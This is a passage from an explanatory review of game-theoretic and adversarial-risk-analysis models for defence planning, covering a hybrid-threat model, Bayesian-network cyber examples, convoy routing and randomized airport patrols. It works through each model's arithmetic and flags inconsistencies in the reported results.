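maximise Σ θₕ wᵢₕ qᵢ pᵢ + Σ γᵢ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is 1 for the chosen measure and 0 for the rest. The thesis defines damage as a negative number, so the plus sign means that spending more money raises the Defender's score. If damage is positive, as in the appendix, the formula should be minimised. The inconsistency may be only a misprint. With negative damage, the formula as printed would give open messaging the highest average score, about 405, ahead of market restrictions at 373.

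The reported ranking looks more like a ranking by expected damage alone, with no weight given to costs. Expected damage is 27 with market restrictions, 77 with resilience, 104 with intelligence sharing, 108 with messaging, 170 with offensive operations and 318 with no measure, which puts market restrictions first and inaction last. But the calculation can't simply have left out costs, because the sensitivity analysis found that they mattered. Something in the published account is wrong or missing, and anyone who wants to use the ranking should first run the public code with the inputs in the appendix.

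Vonk and colleagues warn that results for individual measures are less reliable than general patterns, such as the erratic performance of threats. But that erratic performance is itself largely assumed. The attack probability after open messaging follows Be(0.4, 2), a very lopsided distribution. It is below 5% in about four draws out of ten and above 50% in about one out of eleven, so messaging tends to work either very well or very badly, whatever the rest of the model contains.

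### How much the attack probability matters

Vonk and colleagues calculated SHAP values to find out which inputs most affect the results. These values divide the difference between one result and the average result among the inputs. The attack probability was the most important input for five of the six options. For the sixth, resilience, it came second to the cost. They conclude that even slightly better knowledge of how an attacker responds to countermeasures could greatly improve the assessment of those countermeasures.

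To test this against the appendix, a simple calculation raises one input by a standard deviation, holds the others at their averages, and measures the change in the Defender's expected loss in millions of dollars.

| Measure | Most important input, as reported | Change from attack probability | Change from cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence sharing | Attack probability | 30 | 50 |
| Cyber resilience | Cost | 28 | 50 |
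| Offensive operations | Attack probability | 102 | 30 |
| Market restrictions | Attack probability | 14 | 50 |
| Open messaging | Attack probability | 127 | 235 |
| No measure | Attack probability | 95 | 0 |

For sharing, market restrictions and messaging, the cost has a larger effect than the probability of an attack, contrary to the reported result. This is clearest for market restrictions, which limit the damage so well that raising the probability of an attack by ten percentage points adds only about $12 million to the expected loss. The SHAP analysis may have varied each probability over a wider range than its beta distribution suggests, which would give the probability more weight. The ranking of inputs would then partly reflect the chosen ranges.

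The attack probability matters more for some choices between measures than for others. If the attack probability q is the same under both options, sharing intelligence saves the Defender 631 − 203 = 428 when there is an attack and costs her 150 whether or not there is one. Sharing is therefore better than doing nothing when q is above 150/428, or 0.35. Under the Be(5, 5) distribution, the probability that q is below this threshold is about one in six. A Defender deciding between these two options has good reason to pay for a better forecast, but one choosing between sharing and market restrictions should first check the cost of the restrictions.

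### The game version

In the second version, the attacker sees the measure and then decides whether to attack. Vonk and colleagues use backward induction to find the subgame perfect equilibrium of each of the 1,000 scenarios. The table shows how many scenarios ended in each outcome.

| Measure chosen | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence sharing | 15 | 697 | 712 |
| Market restrictions | 0 | 110 | 110 |
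| Cyber resilience | 1 | 98 | 99 |
| Offensive operations | 3 | 76 | 79 |
| Open messaging | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No measure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Vonk and colleagues attribute the preference for sharing to the Defender's knowledge of the attacker's payoffs, which lets her choose the cheapest measure that will deter him. If sharing and market restrictions would both deter him, she shares. If no measure would, she still tends to share, because sharing limits the damage at a low cost.

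The averages from the appendix show how this works. The attacker's payoff from an attack is the damage he does minus η. This example sets η to 250, an invented figure, and ignores the negligible damage that occurs without an attack.

| Measure | Attacker's payoff from attacking | His response | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence sharing | 203 − 250 = −47 | Stays away | 150 |
| Cyber resilience | 222 − 250 = −28 | Stays away | 300 |
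| Market restrictions | 119 − 250 = −131 | Stays away | 400 |
| Offensive operations | 369 − 250 = 119 | Attacks | 619 |
| No measure | 631 − 250 = 381 | Attacks | 631 |
| Open messaging | 631 − 250 = 381 | Attacks | 1,145 |

Three measures deter the Attacker, and intelligence sharing is the cheapest. Other measures are better when sharing works badly. If an attack would do 300 in damage despite the shared intelligence, he would attack, and the Defender would lose 450. She would do better to pay 300 for resilience, which still deters him. Market restrictions become attractive when resilience also falls short.

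The game replaces the forecast attack probabilities with η, the only input for which Vonk's appendix gives no distribution. With the other inputs at their average values, the choice of measure is not sensitive to this gap, because sharing is best for any η below 631, and above that the attacker leaves even an undefended country alone. But the number of attacks is very sensitive to it, because he attacks despite the sharing only if η is below 203. Without a distribution for η, the low total of 19 attacks in 1,000 scenarios is therefore little evidence of real deterrence.

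Doing nothing is free, so it would have been the defender's best option in almost any game where the attacker was willing to leave an undefended country alone. It was not the best option in any of the 1,000 games, so practically every attacker would attack an undefended country. In at least 697 games, however, the attacker stays away from a country that shares intelligence. The forecast version gave both cases an average attack probability of 0.5. The attacker's responsiveness to intelligence sharing therefore rises from zero in the forecast to about 0.7 or more in the game.

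With the published inputs, and after subtracting costs, sharing is the best measure on average even in the forecast, because it limits damage at low cost. The game also recommends sharing, but because limiting the damage removes the attacker's motive, and showing that connection is the game's main contribution here.

Vonk and colleagues support their findings by saying that the most effective measure is also the most costly, which agrees with other research suggesting that hybrid threats can exhaust a defender economically. But open messaging has the higher average cost in their inputs, and the measure that wins most often in their game is the cheapest of the five.

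### A secret measure that deters

In the game, intelligence sharing deters the attacker, which conflicts with the description of the measure as covert. The forecast leaves the probability of attack unchanged because the attacker is unaware of the sharing. But the game is solved by backward induction with an attacker who knows whether the Defender has shared intelligence and how much less damage he can expect to do if so.

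The MAID can represent the secrecy if the attacker cannot tell sharing apart from doing nothing. Take the average inputs again, with η at 250. On seeing no visible measure, he must judge how likely it is that the Defender has really done nothing. If that probability is p, attacking gives him

631p + 203(1 − p) − 250

which is positive when p is above 0.11. The Defender cannot simply share every time and expect him to stay away, because she could then secretly stop sharing and save 150. Nor can she always do nothing, because he would attack.

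In one equilibrium, both players randomise. The Defender shares with probability 0.89 and does nothing with probability 0.11, which leaves the attacker indifferent. Attacks are now common: he attacks with probability 0.35, which leaves her indifferent between sharing and doing nothing. Her expected loss is 631 × 0.35, or about 221, which is less than the 300 she would pay for resilience but more than the 150 she loses when he can see the sharing.

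The secrecy therefore leaves her about 71 worse off in this example. She might do better to announce the intelligence sharing, provided the announcement is credible and does not reveal how to evade detection. Neither version of the published model can evaluate that option, because the attacker never learns of the sharing in the forecast and always does in the game.

### Threats without punishment

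Open messaging is never the Defender's best choice in the game, although the analysts' figures make it the strongest deterrent in the forecast, with an average attack probability of 0.17. The results differ because the attacker's payoff equation has no term for retaliation, and his cost η depends on whether he attacks but not on which measure the Defender has chosen. The measure can influence him only through the damage he expects to do, and messaging has the same damage distribution as doing nothing. The Defender therefore pays about $514 million on average for messaging that gives the attacker no added reason to hold back.

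The same problem affects offensive cyber operations, but less severely. The model includes how they reduce the average damage from an attack, from 631 to 369, but leaves out the attacker's fear of further operations against his own networks. The game therefore compares measures mainly by how well they deny the attacker success, so its results are not evidence that punishment fails.

Messaging might still be too expensive even if the model included retaliation. But its cost varies widely, and in about 6% of scenarios it is lower than the cost of intelligence sharing. If threats reliably deterred the attacker, messaging would be the best option in most of those scenarios, or roughly 60 instead of none.

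The cost assigned to messaging is also questionable. According to Vonk's appendix, it includes the risky escalation to which the Defender commits herself, and the model applies the full amount whether or not an attack occurs. But a successful threat does not have to be carried out. Suppose 100 of this cost comes from the messaging itself and the other 400 arises only if there is an attack. In the forecast, the expected loss from messaging would fall from 622 to about 275, close to the figure for intelligence sharing. In the game, a successful threat would cost 100, less than the 150 for sharing.

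The threat would also have to be credible. With η at 250, the attacker gains 381 by attacking after a message, so the threat deters him only if he expects to lose more than that through retaliation. If the Defender loses 400 by retaliating and undoes none of the damage, her threat is not credible unless she has committed herself in advance. Modelling this would require another decision node in the MAID, after the attack, at which she retaliates or backs down.

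### A thousand games with known payoffs

In every scenario, the Defender knows the attacker's cost, and both players know how well each measure works. Within each game, neither knows whether an attack will do severe, substantial or negligible damage, and the Bayesian network models that uncertainty. The deeper uncertainty, about what the attacker wants and what deters him, appears only as differences between games, and the Defender knows which game she is in before she chooses.

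The figure of 712 is therefore the number of scenarios in which a fully informed Defender would share intelligence. An uninformed Defender shouldn't necessarily do the same, because the count doesn't reflect how much better or worse each option is. An option could be slightly better than its rivals in 700 scenarios and disastrous in the other 300. In the forecast version, an analyst can find the measure with the lowest expected loss from the average inputs alone, because the draws are independent and the formula only adds and multiplies them. This doesn't work in the game, where the attacker's response can switch from one extreme to the other at a threshold, so the analyst would have to calculate each measure's loss in all 1,000 scenarios and average the results.

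The count of 19 attacks also depends on the Defender knowing which scenario she faces. In 288 scenarios she chose a measure other than intelligence sharing, usually a more expensive one. Sharing is nearly always the cheapest measure, so she probably rejected it because it would not have deterred the attacker. If she had to choose one measure for all 1,000 scenarios and picked sharing, the attacker would probably attack in more than 200 of them.

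An analyst could put this uncertainty inside the game by making the attacker's cost part of the attacker's type. An earlier chapter of Vonk's thesis describes such Bayesian games, but the hybrid-threat model does not use them. Such games would require a common prior over the attacker's costs, whereas adversarial risk analysis needs only the Defender's own probabilities. In that analysis, the Defender chooses a measure before she learns which attacker she faces.

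## Adversarial risk analysis, or forecasting an attacker whose aims are uncertain

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA), which David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks introduced in 2009, lets a Defender choose one defence before she knows which attacker she faces. She solves the attacker's decision problem many times, each time with different assumptions about what he wants and believes, and treats the spread of his choices as a forecast. She then picks the defence with the highest expected utility under that forecast. She could not choose this way from a separate equilibrium for each possible attacker, because she would not know which equilibrium to use.

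### From uncertain aims to a forecast

*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, which Banks and Rios Insua co-wrote, sets out the calculation. If the attacker sees the defence before he acts, it runs as follows:

1. The Defender puts a probability distribution on the attacker's utility for each outcome, and another on the probabilities he assigns to those outcomes.
2. A computer draws one set of utilities and one set of probabilities from these distributions.
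3. For each defence d, it finds the attack that maximises his expected utility under that draw.
4. It repeats the second and third steps thousands of times. The share of draws in which he answers d with attack a is her forecast, p_D(a | d).
5. She puts this table into her own influence diagram and chooses the best defence.

Write Ψ_A(d, a) for the attacker's expected utility, which is random because the Defender is unsure of its ingredients, and ψ_D(d, a) for her own. The forecast and the chosen defence d\* are then

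p_D(a | d) = P(a maximises Ψ_A(d, ·))

d\* maximises Σ p_D(a | d) × ψ_D(d, a), summed over a

The probabilities in the first step are the attacker's, and they may differ from the defender's. This partly answers DHS's complaint about modelling terrorists as decision-makers, which was that nobody knows how the terrorist perceives the consequences of an attack. In some draws he can overrate his chances, while she still calculates the damage from her own figures. She no longer has to assume that his beliefs are accurate, though she has no more data than before.

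ARA can also include uncertainty about how the attacker makes decisions, since he might look for an equilibrium, follow a habit or choose at random.

### An attacker whose prize is unknown

The information asset from Wang and Neil's cybersecurity paper is a convenient test case. Defending it costs the Defender 100 and cuts an attack's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.2. A successful attack costs her 200. Attacking costs the attacker 100, and success earns him a fixed prize of 200, so his expected payoff is 60 if the asset is undefended and −60 if it is defended. As before, defending deters him, and the Defender loses 100 instead of the 160 she would expect to lose without defending.

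Now suppose she doesn't know the prize. The three prizes below, and their probabilities, are invented. Their average is still 200.

| Prize | Probability | Attacks if undefended | Attacks if defended | Loss, undefended | Loss, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.40 | No | No | 0 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.45 | Yes | No | 160 | 100 |
| 600 | 0.15 | Yes | Yes | 160 | 140 |
| Overall | | 0.60 | 0.15 | 96 | 106 |

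The forecast probability of an attack is 0.60 if the asset is undefended and 0.15 if it is defended. The defender's expected loss is 0.60 × 0.8 × 200 = 96 without the defence and 100 + (0.15 × 0.2 × 200) = 106 with it, so she should leave the asset undefended.

Defending wastes 100 if the attacker's prize is 50, saves 60 if it is 200, and saves 20 if it is 600. Weighted by their probabilities, the waste is 40 and the savings are 30, so the defender does better by not defending. She would have defended if she had used the average prize instead of the distribution, or if she had counted equilibria, as in the hybrid-threat model's 1,000 scenarios, because defending is the equilibrium choice in 60% of draws.

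The margin is small, so the advice could easily change. She should defend if the probability of the smallest prize falls below one third and the other two probabilities keep the same ratio. Simulation error matters less, because with 1,000 random draws the estimate of 0.60 would typically be wrong by about 0.015, which changes her expected loss by about 2.5.

### Why the answer need not be an equilibrium

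Wang and Neil point out that an ARA solution need not be a Nash equilibrium, because the Defender computes it from predicted payoffs rather than the attacker's actual ones. Suppose his actual prize is 200. She leaves the asset undefended and he attacks it. Her choice was the best one given what she knew, but it is not part of an equilibrium of the game they are playing, because she would have defended and saved 60 if she had known his prize.

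The contrast with Harsanyi's games of incomplete information is much weaker. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* proves that when the attacker sees the defence before acting, ARA and Bayesian Nash equilibrium recommend the same defence. Each draw in ARA corresponds to a type, and the Defender's distribution over draws corresponds to the prior. In the example, the attacker's choice depends only on his own prize and whether the asset is defended, not on what he thinks the Defender believes about him, so it makes no difference whether the prior is common.

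In games like this, ARA contributes a procedure for building the prior and leads to the same recommendation as an equilibrium analysis. The two methods can differ when the attacker has to act without seeing the defence.

### The value of knowing the attacker's aims

If a spy could tell the Defender the prize before she chose whether to defend the asset, she would leave it undefended if the prize were 50 and defend it otherwise. Her expected loss would be (0.40 × 0) + (0.45 × 100) + (0.15 × 140) = 66. Without the spy, she expects to lose 96, so the information is worth 30 to her, and that is the most she should pay for it.

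All of this value comes from learning whether the prize is 50. Telling 200 from 600 adds nothing, because she would defend in both cases. A source who could identify only the attacker with the largest prize, in one sense the most dangerous, would save her just 3.

Real intelligence can also be wrong. Suppose a source reports whether the prize is small, and is right 80% of the time whether or not it is. She should still follow the report, but her expected loss is now 80, so the source is worth 16, about half as much as a perfect one.

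### What he thinks she will do

If the attacker can't see whether the asset is defended, his choice depends on how likely he thinks a defence is. To forecast his choice, the defender has to estimate what he thinks she will do, which in turn depends on what he thinks she expects him to do. Harsanyi stopped this regress by assuming a common prior. Analysts using ARA usually stop it by assuming that people reason only a limited number of steps ahead.

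In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player doesn't think strategically, a level-1 player chooses the best response to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player does the same against a level-1 opponent, and so on. To start the chain, the Defender needs some account of non-strategic behaviour, and the overview suggests using past frequencies. Suppose the attacker has watched her for eight weeks and seen her defend in two of them. If he starts with one imaginary observation of each option, he estimates the probability that she will defend as (2 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.3.

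Take the prize to be 200 again, and suppose both sides know it. If δ is the probability he gives to a defence, attacking is worth 60 − 120δ to him, so he attacks when δ is below 0.5. If q is the probability she gives to an attack, she loses 100 + 40q by defending and 160q by not defending, so she defends when q is above 5/6. The chain then runs:

- A level-1 attacker puts δ at 0.3, so he attacks.
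- A level-2 Defender expects that attack, so she defends.
- A level-3 attacker expects the defence, so he stays away.
- A level-4 Defender expects him to stay away, so she saves her money.
- A level-5 attacker expects an undefended asset, so he attacks.

The advice reverses every time the Defender thinks two steps further. This game is an unusually awkward case because it has no pure-strategy equilibrium, but it shows that where the Defender stops reasoning can determine the advice.

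The overview offers several ways of choosing that point. One is to rely on experimental evidence. It cites experiments by Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson as showing that players rarely reason beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. Level 2 is a reasonable default for a lone hacker, but less so for a state whose planners have months to prepare. Another way is to stop where the Defender's information runs out and use a deliberately vague distribution there. If she thinks every value of δ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability of an attack is one half, and she leaves the asset undefended. In a third approach, called a mirror equilibrium, she looks for forecasts of the two sides that are consistent with each other within her own model.

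The defender can also assign probabilities to different kinds of reasoner. In the overview's example, the opponent is equally likely to seek an equilibrium, to be at level 0 or to be at level 1. In the hidden version of the asset game, the equilibrium attacker attacks with probability 5/6 and the level-1 attacker always attacks. If the level-0 attacker attacks with probability 1/2, the average probability of an attack is 0.78. That is just below 5/6, so she leaves the asset undefended and expects to lose 124, rather than the 131 she would expect to lose if she defended it. This seems the most honest approach, because she rarely knows how her opponent thinks. However, she needs a probability for each kind of reasoner, and there is seldom much evidence for those probabilities.

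### Putting the method into a Bayesian network

Most analysts who use ARA rely on random draws, but Wang and Neil use commercial Bayesian-network software that divides the ranges of continuous quantities into intervals. The software works by backward induction and splits the probability equally between two tied options.

Wang and Neil's largest single-round example concerns a denial-of-service attack, in which a competitor floods a company's website with traffic. The company can buy no protection or choose one of four levels costing from £2,400 to £12,000. The competitor chooses how many days of the month to attack. Each day costs him £792, and he could lose £2.43 million if someone traces the attack to him. He gains whatever the company loses on the share market. They report that the company should buy the second-lowest level of protection, for £3,600, and expect an attack on all 30 days.

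These results are inconsistent. The company's reported loss is £3,605, which leaves only £5 for damage. Attacking for 30 days would therefore earn the competitor about £5 and cost him £23,760, even if nobody caught him. The example shows that one network can represent many kinds of uncertainty, but the recommendation needs checking.

The network also uses less of ARA than it could. Wang and Neil include uncertainty about the strength, length and success of attacks, but they fix the formula for the attacker's utility, so the Defender is sure of what the attacker wants. Adding a node for an uncertain prize that only the attacker observes would fix this, and it would need just three rows in the asset example.

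### Learning from an attack

The advantage Wang and Neil stress most is that the Defender can enter new observations as the game proceeds. In their example, she chooses 0, 12 or 24 hours of protection on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and the Attacker chooses an attack of 0, 12 or 24 hours on Tuesday and Thursday. On Monday, the model recommends 12 hours of protection and forecasts no attack on Tuesday, but the Attacker attacks for 24 hours. When the Defender replaces the forecast with this observation and solves the model again for the rest of the week, the recommended protection for Wednesday rises from 12 hours to 24.

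However, the forecast for Thursday is still no attack, and the Attacker attacks again, for 12 hours. The first wrong forecast should have made the Defender doubt her assumptions about his aims, but the model treats those aims as known, so she could not use it to revise them.

A distribution over prizes allows this kind of learning. In the uncertain-prize example, the Defender leaves the asset undefended in the first month. If an attack comes, she can rule out the prize of 50, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of 200 from 0.45 to 0.75 and of 600 from 0.15 to 0.25. Her expected loss for the next month is 100 + (0.25 × 0.2 × 200) = 110 if she defends and 160 if she doesn't, so one attack changes her best choice from not defending to defending. If no attack comes, the prize must be 50, and she never needs to defend.

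Leaving the asset undefended therefore has a second benefit, because it reveals exactly what the spy would have told her. This holds only if the attacker decides what to do each month without considering later months. If he expects a larger prize later, he may hold back at first so that she thinks he isn't interested.

### A convoy and an unseen opponent

The overview listed learning from repeated play as an open problem in 2020. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (Banks, Ceyhan and colleagues, 2026) studies one version of this problem and uses simulation to test how much modelling an opponent helps. Its running example is a convoy commander in a city with an insurgency. She incurs a cost for each road she uses and receives a payoff the first time she reaches each junction, but she knows neither amount in advance. Before each move, the insurgent leader can cut the payoff at one neighbouring junction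 by 30%.

The opponent is one of two types, which correspond to levels 0 and 1. A Type 0 opponent reduces the value of the neighbouring junction that is best for the commander. A Type 1 opponent expects her to avoid that junction, so he reduces the second best, unless the best would still be worth more to her than the second best even after a reduction. In that case he reduces the best. The commander starts by treating the two types as equally likely, and updates these probabilities by comparing the payoffs she finds with those she expected.

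Suppose the commander is sure she has moved to the best junction, and the payoff she sees there is three times as likely if someone has reduced it as if no one has. Bayes' rule raises the probability that this opponent is Type 0 from 0.5 to 0.75. The model's commander updates more slowly. She keeps a beta distribution over the chance of meeting Type 0, with a count of 1 for each type at the start, and adds 0.75 to the count for Type 0 and 0.25 to the count for Type 1. The mean of her distribution rises only to 1.75/3, or 0.58. This rule suits an opponent who chooses his approach afresh at every move. Each opponent in the experiment kept to one type, so she could have learned faster.

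Banks and colleagues generated 100 sets of costs and payoffs on a grid of 36 junctions. They ran each set with every combination of four factors, for a total of 5,400 runs: the route-search method (three options), beliefs about payoffs (pessimistic, accurate or optimistic), the opponent (none, Type 0 or Type 1), and whether the commander allowed for an opponent. The average reward was about 70 without an opponent and between 30 and 40 with one. Commanders who allowed for an opponent earned about 5 more than those who didn't when an opponent was present, and nearly 5 less when there was none.

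In the single run that Banks and colleagues illustrate, the commander collects 56.56 with no opponent, 29.63 if she ignores a real one and 41.24 if she allows for him, a gain of more than 11. The average benefit is smaller, and modelling the opponent recovers only about a seventh of what he takes. This gain is modest even though the test favours the commander, because the opponent is always one of the two types in her model and she knows the exact size of his reductions. Errors of 10% in her beliefs about payoffs made almost no difference when an opponent was present.

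The gain and the loss are about equal, so a commander choosing between the two approaches should allow for an opponent only if she thinks it more likely than not that she has one. She might do better by adding "no opponent" as a third type and inferring from the payoffs whether she has one. Banks and colleagues did not test this option, but the same method could handle it.

### Larger games by simulation

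ARA requires a lot of computation in a long game because one optimisation is nested inside another. To judge each defence, the computer must solve the attacker's problem for thousands of possible attackers, and some of those solutions depend on what the Defender would do later. *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Sequential Games* (2019) addresses this difficulty with an older idea, using a single random simulation to average and optimise together.

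The computer treats the Defender's decision as if it were another random quantity. With θ for the outcome and u_D for her utility, it samples combinations of defence, attack and outcome with probability proportional to

u_D(d, θ) × p_D(θ | d, a) × p_D(a | d)

Summing over attacks and outcomes gives a distribution over defences in which each defence's probability is proportional to its expected utility, so the defence sampled most often is the best. This requires positive utilities, so in the uncertain-prize example the analyst could add 400 to all of them. Leaving the asset undefended then has an expected utility of 400 − 96 = 304, and defending it has 294, so the undefended option makes up 50.8% of the samples.

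A difference that small is hard to see, but raising the distribution to a power makes its peak sharper. With a power of 50, the undefended option would make up 84% of the samples. This method is unnecessary for choosing between two options, but it helps when the Defender can spend any fraction of a budget.

*Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2025) extends the method to games with any number of decisions, including simultaneous ones. It assumes a level-2 defender, who expects the attacker to maximise his own utility while treating her as non-strategic. The case study is a disinformation campaign that leads some citizens to catch a disease. The defender and the attacker first simultaneously decide how much of their budgets to invest in preparation. The attacker then sees the defender's investment and chooses the intensity of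 the campaign, from 0 to 1. Finally, the defender decides how much to spend on countermeasures.

They solve it backwards:

1. For 9,261 combinations of her preparation, his intensity and how well she recognises the campaign, they find her best spending on countermeasures. A neural network learns the resulting utilities and fills in the gaps.
2. For 1,681 combinations of the two sides' preparations, they simulate 100 attackers each and record the intensity each one chooses.
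3. They draw 10,000 forecasts of the attacker's preparation. In most of them he invests almost nothing, and in a few he invests everything.
4. They find the Defender's best preparation, which is 0.7 of her budget.

An attacker who has prepared little launches a full-strength campaign if the defender's preparation is below about 0.6, so the recommended 0.7 is just above the level that deters him. At 0.7, she expects that he usually will not have prepared and will not attack, and she will spend nothing more. Occasionally he will have prepared fully and will attack at full strength, and she will spend everything on countermeasures.

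Camacho and colleagues also vary two of their assumptions. When countermeasures work better, the Defender uses them in more situations, and when her preparation counts for more than the Attacker's, he attacks less often. These tests cover only the later decisions, so they don't show how much the 0.7 would change. That matters because the recommendation depends on a threshold in an imagined attacker's behaviour. The figures illustrate the method and aren't a guide to real disinformation budgets.

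Camacho and colleagues describe their method as the first general way to solve influence diagrams with several decision-makers, a problem Ross Shachter posed in 1986. Koller and Milch had already shown how to find equilibria when the players have a limited number of options and share knowledge of the game, so the claim to be first depends on the new method not needing those two conditions. The calculation still becomes burdensome when each side has many decisions, because the analyst has to build a new approximation for almost every stage.

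### Causal graphs that include a reaction

Analysts normally predict the effect of a change in a causal Bayesian network by replacing only the probability tables that the change directly affects. Ramiah, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Graphs of Intelligent Causation*, argue that this is rarely right when an adversary learns of the change and tries to get around it.

In the uncertain-prize example, suppose the asset has always been undefended, so the records contain only the attack rate of 0.60. An analyst who lowered the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.2 to account for the defence, but kept that attack rate, would predict a loss of 100 + (0.60 × 0.2 × 200) = 124. The correct figure is 106, because the defence deters the attacker with a prize of 200.

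Ramiah and colleagues deal with this by adding hidden nodes to the graph for the adversary's intentions, capabilities and knowledge. For each possible defence, the analyst then identifies which tables change and uses ARA to work out how the adversary's reaction alters them. They apply the approach to an enemy state trying to infiltrate an agent into a friendly state. For problems in which the order of events matters most, they recommend a graph based on an event tree rather than a Bayesian network.

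The key assumption is that the Defender's graph also describes how the adversary sees the system. This makes her task much easier, because she only has to estimate the tables that affect his reaction, not his whole picture of the world. But it is a strong assumption in security. An attacker who doesn't know that a sensor exists has a different graph, and so does one who knows of a back door she has never noticed. The second case is more dangerous, because her graph is missing an arrow and she can't find it by putting a distribution over his utilities.

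### Objections to the method

ARA requires the Defender to make many judgments, starting with her own utilities and outcome probabilities. For a level-1 opponent in a game with hidden choices, she also needs distributions over his utilities, his outcome probabilities and the probabilities he assigns to her actions. If she models one more step of his reasoning, she replaces the last of these with three distributions, which describe what he thinks she wants, what outcomes he thinks she expects and what he thinks she expects him to do. According to the overview, every version of the method takes significant effort.

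*Insider threat modeling* answers that Bayesian game theory needs even more probability distributions than ARA. For a simultaneous game with n players, the paper counts n − 1 distributions for ARA and n × (n − 1) for the Bayesian game, or 4 and 20 for five players. ARA needs fewer only because it is used to advise one player, so advising all five would also require 20.

The Defender often needs much less than a full distribution. In the asset example, the attacker attacks the undefended asset if his prize is above 125 and the defended one if it is above 500, so she needs only the probabilities of those two events. But a full distribution also lets her evaluate defences that nobody has tried. Suppose a new measure costs 40 and cuts the chance that an attack succeeds to 0.4. It would deter any attacker with a prize below 250, so the same three prizes give an attack probability of 0.15 and an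 expected loss of 40 + (0.15 × 0.4 × 200) = 52. This is far lower than the expected loss under either original option, and she can calculate it without asking an expert for another forecast.

Harsanyi complained that Kadane and Larkey told players to use subjective probabilities without saying where to get them. ARA partly answers this complaint, because the Defender derives her forecast of the attacker's choice from simpler judgments about what he wants. The overview also shows that ARA keeps some of game theory's constraints on choices. If her forecast gives every attack a positive probability, ARA never recommends a dominated defence, meaning one for which some other defence does at least as well against every attack and better against at least one. If one attack always gives him less utility than another, under every utility function she considers possible, her forecast gives it a probability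 of zero. Harsanyi's complaint still applies to the distribution of the attacker's utilities, which the Defender has to choose herself.

The last objection is that ARA advises only one side. A Defender with an uncooperative opponent wants one-sided advice, but it doesn't account for what happens if he works out how she reasons. That discovery does her no harm if he can see the defence, because he already knows what she chose, but it may harm her if he can't. In the hidden game with three kinds of reasoner, she left the asset undefended and expected to lose 124. An attacker who could reproduce her calculation would know the asset was undefended and would certainly attack, and she would lose 160. If she had always defended, her expected loss would never have exceeded 140.

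## Airport and wildlife patrols against attackers of unknown type and imperfect rationality

An attacker who can reproduce the Defender's calculation knows which target she has left unguarded. If she chooses at random, he may learn how often she guards each target, but he can't tell where the guards will be on a given day. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began planning patrols this way in 2007, and researchers later built related models for national parks in Uganda. Attacks on airports are too rare to show whether the attackers in such models resemble real ones, but poaching is common, and park rangers have recorded it for years.

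### Committing to a random patrol

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and chooses a best response. The fuel depot with uniformed guards was a simple case, but a leader can also commit to playing each action with a set probability. In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues show the benefit with a small game. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

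| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players move at once, the leader plays A, which is better for her whatever the follower does. He therefore plays C, and she gets 2. If she commits to B, he prefers D and she gets 3. If she commits to tossing a coin between A and B, he still prefers D, which gives him 1 on average instead of 0.5 from C, and she gets 3.5. If she raises the probability of A to 2/3, the highest at which he is still willing to choose D, she gets about 3.67.

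At exactly 2/3, the follower is indifferent between C and D. The usual solution, called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that he breaks the tie in the leader's favour, because she could always make him prefer D by lowering the probability of A slightly.

For an invented security example, suppose the Defender has one patrol and two airport terminals. A successful attack is worth 8 to the attacker at the large terminal and 4 at the small one, and costs the Defender the same amount. If the patrol is there, the attack fails, he loses 2 and she loses nothing. She guards the large terminal with probability c and the small one with probability 1 − c, so his expected payoffs are

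Large terminal: 8(1 − c) − 2c = 8 − 10c

Small terminal: 4c − 2(1 − c) = 6c − 2

These are equal when c is 0.625. Below that, he attacks the large terminal and she loses more than 3. Above it, he attacks the small one and she loses 4c, which grows with c. She therefore does best by guarding the large terminal with probability 0.625, and her expected loss is 2.5. If she always guarded the large terminal, he would attack the small one and she would lose 4.

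### Several kinds of attacker

At the Los Angeles airport, software called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) chooses which inbound roads get checkpoints and which terminals get dog patrols. The airport police may face smugglers, other criminals or terrorists, so Pita and colleagues use a Bayesian Stackelberg game, which gives each type of attacker its own payoffs and a probability, as in Harsanyi's games with types.

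Let xᵢ be the probability that the police use deployment i, and pₗ the probability that the attacker is of type l. Each type picks one target j, which the variable qₗⱼ marks with a 1, while every other target gets a 0. If Rₗᵢⱼ is the police's payoff and Cₗᵢⱼ the attacker's, the problem is to

maximise Σ pₗ × Rₗᵢⱼ × xᵢ × qₗⱼ, summed over l, i and j

subject to a condition that makes every type's choice a best response:

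0 ≤ aₗ − Σᵢ Cₗᵢⱼ xᵢ ≤ (1 − qₗⱼ) × M

M is a very large number. The left-hand inequality ensures that no target gives type l a payoff above aₗ. The right-hand inequality has no effect on the targets he rejects, because M is so large, but for the target he chooses its upper bound is zero, so his payoff there must be exactly aₗ. The objective multiplies two unknowns, x and q. Pita and colleagues replace each product with a single new variable so that standard optimisation software can solve the problem.

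The largest game had 784 possible deployments of dog teams over seven terminals. The police wanted it to include four types of attacker, each of which could attack any terminal or none. An older method merges all the types into one attacker with a separate option for each combination of their choices, which gives 4,096 options for four types. That method could not solve games with more than two types within 20 minutes, whereas ARMOR's algorithm solved the game with four in under 80 seconds.

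In a test with two types of attacker, ARMOR's patrol barely changed as the probability of one type rose from 0.1 to 0.9. The example of the two terminals shows how this can happen. Suppose a second type doesn't mind being caught and gets 0 instead of −2. He compares 8(1 − c) with 4c, so he switches to the small terminal only when c reaches 0.667. The Defender's best c is still 0.625 if this type's probability is below one third, and 0.667 if it is above. No other value is ever best, so a rough idea of the probability is usually enough.

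The types' payoffs matter more, because they determine where each type switches. If the small terminal were worth 6 to the original attacker instead of 4, his switching point would fall from 0.625 to 0.56. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), an overview of this research programme, the team got the airport's payoffs by consulting extensively with its security experts, who ultimately based them on the number of people an attack might kill.

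### Results at the airport

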